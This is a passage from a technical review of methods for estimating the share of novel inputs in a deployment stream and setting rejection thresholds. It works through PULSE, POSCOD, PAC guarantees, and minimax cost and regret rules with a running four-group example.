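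Sanderson and Scott estimate each known class's share of the deployment stream separately, using the smallest ratio of an input's frequency in the stream to its frequency in that class. They subtract the sum of these shares from one to get the novel share. The estimate is consistent if every class has some inputs that no mixture of the other classes could produce, such as very clear examples of a handwritten digit.

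With many classes, though, the errors add up. Each estimate is the largest share that the class could have, so it tends to be too high. If there are 50 known classes and each estimate is half a percentage point too high, the estimated novel share is 25 points too low.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, therefore use the class estimates only to find the relative proportions of the known classes. Their method, PULSE, rescales the estimates to add up to one and resamples the labelled data to match. The resampled data should then have the same mix of classes as the familiar inputs in the stream, and a single comparison of the resampled data with the stream gives the novel share.

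The experiments compared PULSE with the class-by-class method and with a single pooled comparison that ignores label shift. The share of novel inputs ranged from 22% on CIFAR-10 to 64% on Tabula Muris. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Pooled | Class by class | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 33.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 4.6 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
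| Entity30 (photographs) | 13.5 | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups-20 (messages) | 17.6 | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris (cell biology) | 7.1 | 30.7 | 5.8 |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 8.3 | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE had the smallest error on six of the seven datasets. The paper describes it as the best on all seven, but the pooled comparison had a smaller error on CIFAR-100. The class-by-class method did well on CIFAR-10, which has few classes, but was off by about 30 percentage points or more on five of the others. PULSE's typical error of 4 to 8 points would be tolerable if the novel share were 40% but not if it were 5%, and none of these tests had a share that low.

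Garg and colleagues also study when the shares are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them. Either of two conditions is enough. Under "strong positivity", every known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, known or novel. Under "separability", novel inputs never fall where familiar ones do, and no known class has a distribution that is a weighted combination of the others. It is necessary but not sufficient to meet a weaker condition, that the known classes can be told apart statistically in some region without novel inputs. They construct a case where two such regions give different shares.

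The error bound for the known classes' shares grows with the number of classes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of classes requires eight times as much labelled data and four times as much unlabelled data to keep the same guarantee. Because this is an upper bound on the error, less data may be enough in practice.

### Assuming a form for the novel class

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, allow the novel class to overlap with the known ones everywhere. In exchange, they assume that the logarithm of the density ratio between any two classes is a linear function of chosen features:

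density of class k = density of class 0 × exp(α_k + β_k · features).

The novel class must also follow this formula, but the density of class 0 can take any form. If the novel distribution contained a hidden portion of class 0, the logarithm of the ratio of its density to that of class 0 would flatten out instead of staying linear. The formula rules this out, so it replaces the earlier assumption of irreducibility.

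An iterative procedure estimates the shares, starting from a guess. It calculates the probability that each unlabelled input belongs to each class, refits a logistic regression with those probabilities as weights, and averages the probabilities to get new shares. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. Because the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, Liu and colleagues recommend trying several starting points. They also derive confidence intervals, which they believe are the first valid ones for this problem.

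In simulations with 1,200 labelled and 1,200 unlabelled inputs and a novel share of 40%, the typical (root mean square) error was 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true novel share in 94 to 95% of runs. But the simulated classes were bell-shaped distributions that satisfied the formula exactly.

Liu and colleagues then used real data on mobile phones in four price ranges and treated the most expensive range as novel. With 750 labelled phones, 1,250 unlabelled ones and a true novel share of 40%, their estimate was 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7 to 44.2%. PULSE was slightly closer at 38.8%. PULSE did much worse on the three known ranges, which it put at 11%, 13% and 37% when the true share of each was 20%. This is a fairly easy test, since price ranges have a natural order and a linear formula probably suits them. An operator can check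 the formula against data from the known classes but can't check it directly for the novel one.

### When the known classes themselves change

Label shift is still a restrictive assumption. A class such as "fracture" covers many kinds of accident, and the proportions of these kinds can change when an industry grows. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) calls any change in the distribution of known-class inputs a background shift.

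They prove that strong positivity is no longer enough under background shift. For any algorithm, there is a problem where strong positivity holds and a perfect classifier exists, but the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. Without labels, there is no way to tell whether a cluster of unusual accident descriptions is a new kind of injury or a known injury from an industry that was absent from the training data.

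Chaudhari and colleagues replace strong positivity with two other assumptions. Novel inputs must be separable from known-class inputs, and every known-class input in deployment must be of a kind that could have appeared in training. The novel share is then the fraction of deployment inputs that could not have appeared in training. The smallest ratio is no longer relevant, because a background shift can make any ratio smaller.

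These assumptions exclude near novelty. In the four-group example, drift among familiar inputs alone could explain any stream, so the lower bounds of 9.3% and 4.3% both drop to zero.

CoLOR trains one network with several novelty detectors, each for a different candidate share. Each detector is trained to flag at least its candidate share of the unlabelled inputs and as few training inputs as possible. Among the detectors that flag less than 1% of held-out training inputs, CoLOR keeps the one that flags the most unlabelled inputs. The share of the stream that this detector flags can serve as an estimate of π.

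The 1% limit applies to training data, so a rare kind of familiar input that becomes common in deployment could add much more than one percentage point to the estimated share of novel inputs. Even one extra point would matter if the true share were only 1 or 2%.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested CoLOR with fewer novel inputs than most earlier studies used. The average novel share was 7% for photographs of scenes and for product reviews, and 16% for CIFAR-100. They report that background shift considerably weakened other methods and that CoLOR did better, particularly when novel inputs were rare. They mainly measured how well each method detects novel inputs and classifies familiar ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the estimated share.

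### Adding outside knowledge

Without irreducibility, the operator needs some information beyond the two samples. Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by moving some of the unlabelled inputs that look most familiar into the familiar sample before estimating. They argue that this reduces the error when irreducibility fails and changes nothing when it holds.

In large samples, no method that uses only these two samples can do both. The near stream looks the same whether it contains 4.3% or 10% novel inputs, so any method has to give the same estimate in both cases. If it keeps the correct estimate of 4.3% in the first case, it can't move towards 10% in the second. Their method may still help on datasets where irreducibility usually fails, but it would then introduce an error on datasets where irreducibility holds.

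Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) do use outside information in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*. One application is detecting radioactive caesium. A detector records gamma rays from the caesium and from background radiation, which covers every energy that caesium emits. The caesium distribution is known and the background distribution is not, so irreducibility fails. But physicists know enough about background radiation to estimate its minimum contribution at certain energies.

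Zhu and colleagues prove that it is enough to know one number about one region. Let s be the highest probability, anywhere in the region, that a deployment input is familiar. Then

familiar share = s × (smallest ratio of deployment to familiar density in the region).

In the near version, group A makes up 67% of the stream and familiar inputs in A make up 63% of the stream, so s is 0.63/0.67, or 94%. Multiplying s by the ratio for A, 0.957, gives the correct familiar share of 90%.

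The method randomly discards some unlabelled inputs from region A, so that a fraction s of them remains. It then runs any ordinary estimator on the remaining unlabelled inputs and multiplies the result by the fraction of all unlabelled inputs that it kept. With a suitable estimator, the error shrinks at a rate of about √(log n / n). Setting s too high is safe, because the large-sample error is never worse than it would be without discarding any inputs. If the operator knew only that at most 97% of the inputs in A were familiar, the lower bound on π would still rise from 4.3% to 7.2%.

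A reviewer could estimate s by checking deployment inputs from group A. With 500 checks and unlimited unlabelled data, the standard error of π would be about 1 percentage point. But checking 500 random inputs from the whole stream would estimate π directly, with a standard error of 1.3 points and no assumptions about novel or familiar inputs. With only 2,500 inputs in each of the unlabelled and familiar samples, the direct count would be more accurate. The method of Zhu and colleagues is more useful when the available expert can judge only some kinds of input, or when the knowledge it needs comes from physics instead of labels.

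## Turning an estimated share into a threshold

An operator who has estimated π, the share of novel inputs, also needs the likelihood ratio g to apply the cost-based rule for declining inputs. Nobody has a clean sample of novel inputs from which to measure g. But the operator does have samples of deployment inputs and familiar inputs, and can use them to estimate m(x), the density of deployment inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. Most estimators of π use this same ratio.

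### The cost-based rule without g

The mixture formula says that m = (1 − π) + π · g. Subtracting 1 − π from both sides and then dividing by 1 − π gives

π · g(x) / (1 − π) = m(x) / (1 − π) − 1.

The left side is the odds that an input at x is novel, which is how g enters the cost-based rule. The rule therefore becomes: decline x when

r(x) + (e2 − e3) · [m(x) / (1 − π) − 1] > e1.

The rule requires only the costs, r, m and π. In the far version of the four-group example, with a novel share of 10%, m is 1.15 for group C. The odds that an input in C is novel are therefore 1.15/0.9 − 1 = 0.28, which matches the group's 300 novel and 1,080 familiar inputs out of 10,000 inputs overall.

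A lower π makes 1 − π larger and the odds smaller for every input. For given values of r and m, underestimating π therefore always pushes the rule towards accepting, and overestimating it pushes the rule towards declining.

With the usual costs (e1 = 0.25, e2 = 1, e3 = 0), the best rule when 10% of inputs are novel is to decline B, C and D. The operator will choose this rule with any estimate of π between 4.2% and 26.2%. If the estimate is lower, the operator will answer C, which adds 0.008 to the average cost per input. If it is higher, the operator will decline everything, which adds 0.140.

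An error in m can do more harm than an error in π. Suppose the familiar and deployment samples contain 1,000 inputs each, with about 120 of the familiar inputs and 138 of the deployment inputs in group C. The standard error of the estimate of m is then 0.13. The rule declines C only if this estimate exceeds 1.08, so an operator who knows π exactly would still wrongly answer C about 30% of the time. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the error rate falls to about 5%.

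### When the estimate of π is too low

Without irreducibility, estimators that use the smallest value of m underestimate π. In the near version of the example, their estimates are 43% of the true share. The next table shows how this changes the rule.

| Group | Declining is cheaper when π exceeds | The operator declines when π exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28.7% | never |
| B | always | always |
| C | 5.7% | 7.0% |
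| D | 1.5% | 1.8% |

At a true share of 6.5%, for example, the estimate is 2.8%, and the operator answers C when declining it would result in a lower loss. But wrongly answering C adds only 0.006 at most to the loss per input, and wrongly answering D adds less than 0.001.

The damage is limited because m comes directly from the data and already reflects the extra inputs in C and D. An operator who knew g and combined it with the same low estimate of π would keep answering inputs in C until the true share reached 13.2%.

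Group A is a more serious problem. Taking the smallest ratio as the familiar share means assuming that A contains no novel inputs, so the estimated odds for A are zero whatever the true share. At a true share of 40%, the operator still answers the inputs in A, although declining everything would result in a much lower loss.

### Estimating the errors of a whole rule

It is also possible to avoid estimating m separately for every input. Sanderson and Scott estimate the error rate of a whole rule instead. In a simplified form that treats the known classes together, the fraction of the stream that is novel and gets an answer is

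fraction of the stream accepted − (1 − π) × familiar acceptance rate.

In the far version with 10% novel inputs, the rule that declines B and D accepts 77.3% of the stream and 82% of familiar inputs. The formula estimates that accepted novel inputs make up 77.3% − 0.9 × 82% = 3.5% of the stream. This is correct, because the rule accepts 35% of the novel inputs. Adding the mistakes on familiar inputs, which the operator can measure on labelled data, gives the rule's total error. The operator can then compare many candidate rules and keep the best.

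Sanderson and Scott prove that this procedure approaches the lowest possible error as the samples grow, if their form of irreducibility holds and the set of candidate rules grows slowly enough. They note that the result extends to cases where some errors count more than others. Their experiments test the estimates of the class shares but not the rejector.

Underestimating π again favours acceptance, because it understates the share of inputs that are novel and answered, and does so most for the most permissive rules. If the estimate of π is one percentage point too low, that share is understated by 0.82 points for the rule above and by a full point for a rule that answers everything.

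### Catching a chosen fraction of novel inputs

Some operators would rather set the fraction of novel inputs they catch than decide how bad each mistake is. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species missing from the classifier's training data. The scientists want an alarm for, say, 95% of those specimens, with as few false alarms as possible.

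The method takes any novelty score and finds how it is distributed among novel inputs by subtraction. For a score u,

fraction of novel inputs scoring at most u = [fraction of deployment inputs scoring at most u − (1 − π) × fraction of familiar inputs scoring at most u] / π.

To miss at most a fraction q of novel inputs, the operator picks the highest threshold u at which this result is no more than q and flags every input that scores above u.

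Suppose the score ranks the four groups from least to most novel as A, B, C, D, and the operator wants to catch 90% of novel inputs. The table uses the far version with a true share of 10%. Its last three columns give the calculated fraction of novel inputs for three assumed values of π.

| Scores up to and including | Familiar | Deployment | Novel, assuming 5% | Novel, assuming 10% | Novel, assuming 20% |
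|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 63.5% | −60% | 5% | 37.5% |
| B | 85% | 77.5% | −65% | 10% | 47.5% |
| C | 97% | 91.3% | −17% | 40% | 68.5% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the operator uses the true share, the result stays within 10% up to group B, so they flag C and D and catch 90% of novel inputs. If they assume half the true share, they flag only D and catch 60%. If they assume double, they flag everything.

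The negative fractions show that a 5% share is impossible here, since the data rule out any share below 9.3%. With small samples, though, negative values can also arise by chance. Liu and colleagues tried forcing the calculated curve to be a valid distribution, but this didn't improve the results.

### The guarantee and the samples it requires

Liu and colleagues prove that, if π is known and each of the two samples contains more than

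½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · [(2 − π)/π]²

inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the threshold catches at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of novel inputs. Here ε is an allowance for sampling error. The proof assumes that the scores have continuous distributions, unlike those in the four-group example.

To catch at least 90% of novel inputs with 95% confidence, an operator could set q, ε and δ to 0.05. Each sample then needs about 7,900 inputs if half the stream is novel, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is. The required sample size grows this fast because the method divides a difference between two measured fractions by π, which magnifies measurement errors when π is small. At a share of 10%, the proof requires each fraction to be accurate to within 0.26 percentage points.

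This guarantee covers novel inputs, unlike the conformal one. A poor detector still catches the chosen fraction of them, but it may flag most familiar inputs too. The operator can measure that false alarm rate on the familiar sample before using the threshold.

The threshold remains valid if π changes later, provided that novel inputs keep the same distribution. Liu and colleagues say that this assumption is inappropriate when an adversary chooses the inputs. The assumption would also fail if the next new species in a survey looked different from the last one.

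The bound is loose, so smaller samples can be enough in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with nine measurements per input. Novel inputs had unusually high values on three or four of the nine. The score came from an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits of the data separate a point from the rest. The table shows the percentage of novel inputs caught, averaged over 100 repetitions. The target was 98%.

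| Novel share | 100 inputs per sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| 5% | 82.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| 20% | 94.6 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| 50% | 97.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

With 10,000 inputs per sample and a 10% share of novel inputs, 95 of the 100 runs reached the catch rate that the theorem would guarantee only with about 860,000 inputs. But at a 1% share, the method missed its target by several percentage points, even though the operator in these tests knew the share, π, exactly.

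*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2018 work and reran the tests on real data. On six standard datasets with a target catch rate of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and the novel share, compared with 3.6% to 26.9% in the 2018 version. The catch rate came very close to 95% on the datasets with the largest samples.

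The 2022 paper also shows how to divide a fixed number of inputs between the two samples. An even split is nearly best when novel inputs are rare, but more of the inputs should come from deployment as the share of novel inputs rises.

### Needing an upper bound and having a lower one

If π, the share of novel inputs, is unknown, an operator can use an upper bound in its place and keep the guarantee. This requires a detector that Liu and colleagues call admissible. A detector is admissible if, for every score, the fraction of familiar inputs at or below that score is at least as large as the fraction of deployment inputs at or below it. A detector that ranks familiar inputs as more novel than the novel ones, as MCM did on colorectal tissue, is not admissible.

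A loose upper bound on π can cause many more false alarms. In the 2022 tests, overstating π by at most one percentage point raised the catch rate by 0.1 to 4.7 points, but raised the false alarm rate by as much as 24.6 points. In the four-group example, if the operator assumes 11% instead of 10%, the calculated fraction for group A alone is 10.9%, which exceeds the 10% limit, so the operator flags everything.

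However, unlabelled data give only a lower bound on π. In the near version, this bound is 4.3%, while the true share is 10%. Using 4.3%, the method flags C and D and appears to catch 97% of novel inputs, but it catches only 50% because the other half fall in A and B. More unlabelled data would not reveal the mistake, since this calculation already uses the exact frequencies.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues wrote that they believed a method for estimating a tight upper bound on the share of novel inputs was possible, but they had not found one. Any share above the true one also fits the data, so such a method has to use labels or make an assumption about novel inputs.

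If irreducibility holds, the operator only has to allow for sampling error. In the 2022 paper, several of the nine estimators compared for the smallest share that fits the data led to usable thresholds. Such an estimate may work well on average, but the guarantee doesn't hold if it is slightly too low.

Confidence intervals don't automatically solve the problem either. Sanderson and Scott calculate an upper limit for a class's share from training examples of that class. They calculate the lower limit by subtracting the upper limits of all other classes from one. The novel class has no training examples, so it gets only a lower limit.

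Experts can provide an upper bound on the share of novel inputs by checking a random sample of the stream. If 50 of 500 inputs are novel, the share is below about 12.5% with 95% confidence. But the operator can then set the threshold directly from the scores of those 50 inputs, without estimating π. If the operator flags everything that scores at least as high as the second-lowest of the 50, the threshold catches at least 90% of later novel inputs with about 97% confidence, again assuming that the distribution of novel inputs stays the same.

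At a share of 10%, these 500 checks therefore give about the same guarantee as 315,000 familiar and 315,000 unlabelled inputs. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the theorem is loose, but many organizations could check 500 inputs. Finding enough novel inputs takes longer when they are rarer. Using the lowest score among 29 novel inputs as the threshold is enough for 95% confidence, but at a share of 1%, finding those 29 means checking about 2,900 inputs.

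### POSCOD

Liu and colleagues' threshold deals only with novelty, not with likely errors on familiar inputs. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues introduced a method for both called POSCOD, which learns from labelled familiar data and an unlabelled mixture:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled data, and estimate r as one minus its top probability.
2. Pool the familiar and unlabelled inputs, and train a second model to predict which sample each input came from.
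3. Calculate π and the likelihood ratio from the second model's output.
4. Score each input by r + [αt/(1 − α)] · g, the best score for a minimum familiar acceptance rate t and a weight α on novel acceptance.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts a fraction t of the familiar data.

The second model differs from ordinary logistic regression. Let c be the size of the unlabelled sample divided by that of the familiar one. The probability that an input x in the pool came from the familiar sample is

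1 / [1 + c · m(x)] = 1 / [1 + c · (1 − π) + c · π · g(x)].

This probability can't exceed 1 / [1 + c · (1 − π)], because the unlabelled sample also contains familiar inputs. Ordinary logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which has no such ceiling below 1. Franc and colleagues add a constant, a, to get a "corrected sigmoid":

1 / [1 + a + exp(linear function of the features)].

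The constant a corresponds to c · (1 − π), so the estimate of π is 1 − a/c. The formula is exact if the features of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves with different centres and the same spread. Franc and colleagues say that other distributions can also fit well enough, and that users should check this on their own data.

Small shares of novel inputs are hard to estimate because they barely raise the ceiling. With samples of equal size, the ceiling is exactly 50% when none of the unlabelled inputs are novel, 50.3% when a hundredth are, 52.6% when a tenth are, and 66.7% when half are. POSCOD also requires irreducibility, which Franc and colleagues consider typical of real applications, though novel inputs that closely resemble known ones can violate it.

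### How errors in π affect POSCOD

The estimate of π affects how POSCOD balances likely errors against novelty. POSCOD uses m/π in place of g, which equals m/π minus a constant, because subtracting a constant from every score only moves the threshold. Halving the estimate of π therefore doubles the weight on novelty. The estimate doesn't affect how many familiar inputs POSCOD accepts, because the operator sets the threshold on familiar data.

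In the far version with a 10% share, α = 0.1 and t = 0.9, POSCOD declines D and about half of B when it uses the correct π. With an estimate of 5%, it declines D and more than half of C instead. The familiar acceptance rate is 90% either way, but selective risk rises from 5.8% to 8.5% and novel acceptance falls from 38% to 22.5%. Underestimating π thus makes this rule stricter about novelty, whereas it makes the cost-based rule favour acceptance.

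Narasimhan and colleagues convert m to g in a similar way, so their method has the same sensitivity when the user fixes the weight on g in advance. For group C, the correct g is 2.5, but an estimated share of 5% gives 4.0 and one of 20% gives 1.75.

The published POSCOD algorithm sets its threshold on the same labelled data that trained the classifier. Balachandran's results for thresholds set on training data suggest holding out some familiar data to set the threshold.

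### POSCOD with fewer novel inputs

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD in 2024 with ImageNet photographs as the familiar data. They reported the combined risk averaged over acceptance rates, where lower is better. When half of the unlabelled images were novel, POSCOD scored between 4.2 and 7.4 on five sets of novel images, about as well as the version that learned g from clean novel samples.

Franc and colleagues also found that the corrected sigmoid improved the combined score by 0.7 to 1.4 points over the ordinary one on all five sets. But when they used the estimated ratio without r, the ordinary sigmoid did better on every set. The correction seems to help mainly by putting the ratio on the right scale for adding it to r.

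In another experiment, Franc and colleagues varied the share of novel images in the unlabelled training sample from 10% to 50% and kept the test images the same. The last column of the table gives the best combination of confidence and an existing novelty score, which they chose by its performance on the test images.

| Novel images | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Best existing combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
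| SSB-Hard | 17.2 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 16.0 |
| NINCO | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 9.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Textures | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| iNaturalist | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The novel images in SSB-Hard and NINCO resemble familiar classes. In NINCO, for example, a marbled newt is novel although a common newt is familiar. The iNaturalist images show plants from classes that ImageNet lacks. With 10% novel images, POSCOD still did well on iNaturalist and textures, but on SSB-Hard it was barely better than confidence alone, which scored 17.4.

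The figures for 50% match those the paper gives elsewhere for a weight tuned on the test images. With the weight from the formula, POSCOD scored 6.4 on SSB-Hard and 4.2 on iNaturalist, so tuning can explain only a small part of the improvement.

Performance probably declines on near novelty because any error in m is multiplied by 1/π in g. An error of 0.05 in m changes g by 0.1 when half of the unlabelled inputs are novel, and by 0.5 when a tenth are. Such errors matter less on far novelty, where g is very large for most novel inputs. Franc and colleagues expect POSCOD to fail as the share approaches zero, and they tested no share below 10%.

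POSCOD succeeded on far novelty when 10% of the images were novel. This is consistent with the CIFAR-100 experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues, whose trained rejector also did well at that share when the novel images came from collections quite unlike CIFAR-100.

### Related methods from 2025

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses a similar problem, also with labelled familiar data and an unlabelled mixture. In its setting, the novel classes in the test data can differ from those in the unlabelled sample. This is more realistic for an operator who expects new kinds of input to keep appearing, but neither Liu and colleagues' guarantee nor POSCOD's estimate of g covers that case.

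*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead uses substitute novel examples to estimate g for each pixel of an image. Because the operator knows which training examples are novel, they can calculate the ratio without estimating π. But the ratio then describes the substitutes, which may not resemble the novel inputs in deployment, and the cost-based rule still needs a value of π from another source.

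## Choosing a threshold when only a range for the share is known

An operator who can't measure π, the share of novel inputs, may still be confident that it is below 20%. That range is sometimes enough to choose a rule. When it isn't, the operator can still limit the extra loss from a wrong choice.

### Drawing each rule as a line

A fixed rule has one average loss on familiar inputs and another on novel inputs. If π is the share of novel inputs, the rule's average loss on the whole stream is 1 − π times the first plus π times the second. Plotted against π, this is a straight line from the loss on familiar inputs at π = 0 to the loss on novel inputs at π = 1.

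In the far version of the four-group example, with the usual costs, the cost of the rule that declines B and D rises from 0.065 to 0.35 as the share of novel inputs goes from 0 to 100%, while the cost of the rule that also declines C falls from 0.089 to 0.05. Both rules have a cost of 0.086 when the share is 7.4%.

*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) draws such lines for ordinary two-class classifiers. On Japanese credit applications, a decision tree made fewer errors than a much simpler one-question rule when less than 44.5% of applications were positive, and more errors above that, which a single accuracy figure for each classifier would not have shown.

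The lowest line at each share shows the loss an operator who knew π would incur. According to *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012), this lower boundary is always concave. In the example, it rises from 0.064 when no inputs are novel to 0.086 at a share of 7.4%, then falls to zero when all inputs are novel, because declining a novel input incurs no loss.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, instead plot each classifier as a point, with its false alarm rate on one axis and its hit rate on the other. The classifiers that could be best under some conditions lie on the outer edge of the points, and a range of class shares and costs selects part of that edge. If that part contains only one classifier, the operator can choose it without knowing the shares or costs more precisely. In the four-group example, a range of 10% to 50% leaves only the rule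 that declines B, C and D, while a range of 1% to 20% leaves two candidates.

The same analysis applies to a combined rejector if the loss on familiar inputs includes wrong labels as well as needless reviews. *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers* (Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues, 2006) studies a system in which one stage separates the known classes and another rejects unfamiliar data. Improving one stage can make the other worse, so the paper uses trade-off curves to help choose both the model and the reject threshold.

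### Minimax cost and minimax regret

A cautious operator might choose the rule with the lowest maximum cost over the range, which is called the minimax cost. If the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the maximum cost is 0.35 for declining B and D, and 0.089 for declining B, C and D.

Mixing the two rules lowers the maximum slightly. Provost and Fawcett show that an operator can get any compromise between two classifiers by tossing a weighted coin for each input. If the operator declines B, C and D 88% of the time and only B and D the other 12%, the line becomes flat at 0.086. No rule has a lower maximum, because none gets below 0.086 when the share is 7.4%, which statisticians call the least favourable share.

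Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, warn that minimizing the highest cost can be too conservative. In direct marketing, for example, it can mean planning as if there were no potential customers. The four-group example has the same problem if declining a novel input costs 0.25, like any other review. The minimax rule then declines every input, at a cost of 0.25, without using the classifier.

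They propose minimizing the largest regret instead. Regret is how much a rule's loss exceeds that of the best rule for the true share. With the 0.25 penalty for declining novel inputs, the minimax regret rule declines all of B, C and D but only a random 6% of A.

Regret can also be the more cautious criterion. With the usual costs and no information about π, the minimax regret is 0.044. The rule that achieves it declines B, C, D and a random 12% of A, which is more than the minimax cost rule declines. This happens because the best rule has zero cost when every input is novel, so the regret of any other rule at that extreme equals its full cost.

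### What a rough bound is worth

The next table shows how the two criteria respond to different information about π.

| Known range for π | Minimax cost | Groups declined | Minimax regret | Groups declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0.086 | B, D, 88% of C | 0.044 | B, C, D, 12% of A |
| at most 20% | 0.086 | B, D, 88% of C | 0.016 | B, D, 61% of C |
| at most 10% | 0.086 | B, D, 88% of C | 0.007 | B, D, 21% of C |
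| at most 5% | 0.079 | B, D | 0.001 | B, 95% of D |
| at least 9.3% | 0.085 | B, C, D | 0.037 | B, C, D, 26% of A |
| 9.3% to 20% | 0.085 | B, C, D | 0 | B, C, D |

Learning that at most 20% of inputs are novel doesn't change the minimax cost, because the least favourable share is still possible. But it cuts the minimax regret by almost two thirds, because it rules out streams of mostly novel inputs. An operator who looked only at the highest cost would therefore miss the value of the bound.

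Unlabelled data can supply the lower bound of 9.3% when the true share is 10%. This bound alone reduces the regret only to 0.037. Adding an upper bound of 20% reduces it to zero, because declining B, C and D is then best throughout the range.

An operator who does not want to randomize can decline B, C and D when the share is at most 20%, but this raises the largest regret from 0.016 to 0.026. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also considered random mixtures of classifiers, but thought that cases requiring them were uncommon and that a more flexible classifier would usually be a better remedy.

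Uncertain costs are harder to handle than uncertain shares, and *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* notes that methods for one don't apply directly to the other. If answering a novel input costs anywhere from 1 to 10, the worst case is always 10, so the minimax cost rule uses only that value. With no bound on π, it would decline B, C and D, along with 62% of A.

### Worst cases or a prior

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they don't use evidence about which shares are likely. Suppose an operator expects a share of about 2%. Declining B and D would then have a cost of 0.071 per input, compared with 0.086 for the minimax cost rule. Over 10,000 inputs, the difference equals the cost of 154 ordinary wrong answers. The minimax regret rule for shares up to 20% has a cost of 0.081 per input, which is still a large increase over 0.071 for protection against a share the operator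 considers improbable.

Alternatively, the operator can use a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of π. Only its mean matters when choosing a fixed rule, as with a share that changes from day to day, and the mean is much easier to estimate than the whole distribution. The operator should answer C if the mean is below 7.4% and decline C if it is above.

But a prior that treats all shares as equally likely isn't neutral. Its mean is 50%, so the operator would decline C even if all the evidence pointed to a share near 1%. Drummond and Holte quote a related objection from Adams and Hand about two classifiers whose performance curves cross. They say a summary that averages over both sides of the crossing "would be worthless" if we know which side applies.

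Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that the mean often depends on rare events whose probabilities nobody can estimate well. Suppose the share is 1% in an ordinary year and one third in an outbreak year. The operator should decline C if the chance of an outbreak year is above about 20%. Few people could defend an estimate of 15% over 25%, yet in an outbreak year, answering C raises the loss per input from 0.076 to 0.160.

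An operator can combine the two approaches. Someone who can't name a single prior may still be able to give a range for its mean. Since only the mean matters, the minimax regret is the same as if this were a range for π itself. The operator can use past evidence to set the range, then use the regret criterion to choose a threshold for that range. This seems better than pretending to know π or preparing for every share up to 100%. The combined approach doesn't work for an organization that one very bad year would ruin, because the costs then no longer simply add up.

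### Several possible kinds of novelty

These figures apply only if the operator knows how novel inputs are distributed among the groups. If novel inputs might be near or far, the operator can calculate each rule's cost and regret for both kinds and use the larger value of each. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) likewise defines maximum regret over a set of plausible distributions.

If the share of novel inputs is at most 20%, allowing for near novelty raises the minimax cost from 0.086 to 0.151, and the minimax-cost rule declines B, C and D. The minimax regret rises only from 0.016 to 0.018, with a rule that declines B, D and 70% of C. Streams that mix near and far inputs can't make either figure worse. The regret barely changes because even an operator who knew the kind and share of novel inputs couldn't avoid most of the added cost. A low regret therefore doesn't mean that users are safe from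 wrong answers.

The set of possible distributions has to exclude some distributions. If novel inputs could fall into the four groups in any proportions, the minimax cost rule for shares up to 20% would decline all inputs in B and answer a random 21% of the inputs in each of A, C and D. Its cost would be 0.211 per input, and it would not use the novelty score.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a narrower set. Its detector monitors a vehicle's prediction errors for signs of an unfamiliar situation. When the distribution of errors in such situations is unknown, the method assumes only that this distribution shifts by at least a chosen amount, and the resulting test is approximately minimax over all such shifts. For an injury survey, one might similarly assume that at least half of novel descriptions fall outside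 group A.

### What reviewers can add

People can narrow the range by checking a few randomly chosen inputs. If 39 inputs include no novel ones, the share is below 7.4% with 95% confidence, which is low enough to justify answering C in the far version. C's switching point is lower in the near version, so it takes 52 checks with no novel inputs.

But reviewers usually see only the inputs the classifier declines, so they can't count the novel inputs it answers. If 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are novel and the rule declines B and D, reviewers will find 650 novel inputs and miss the other 350.

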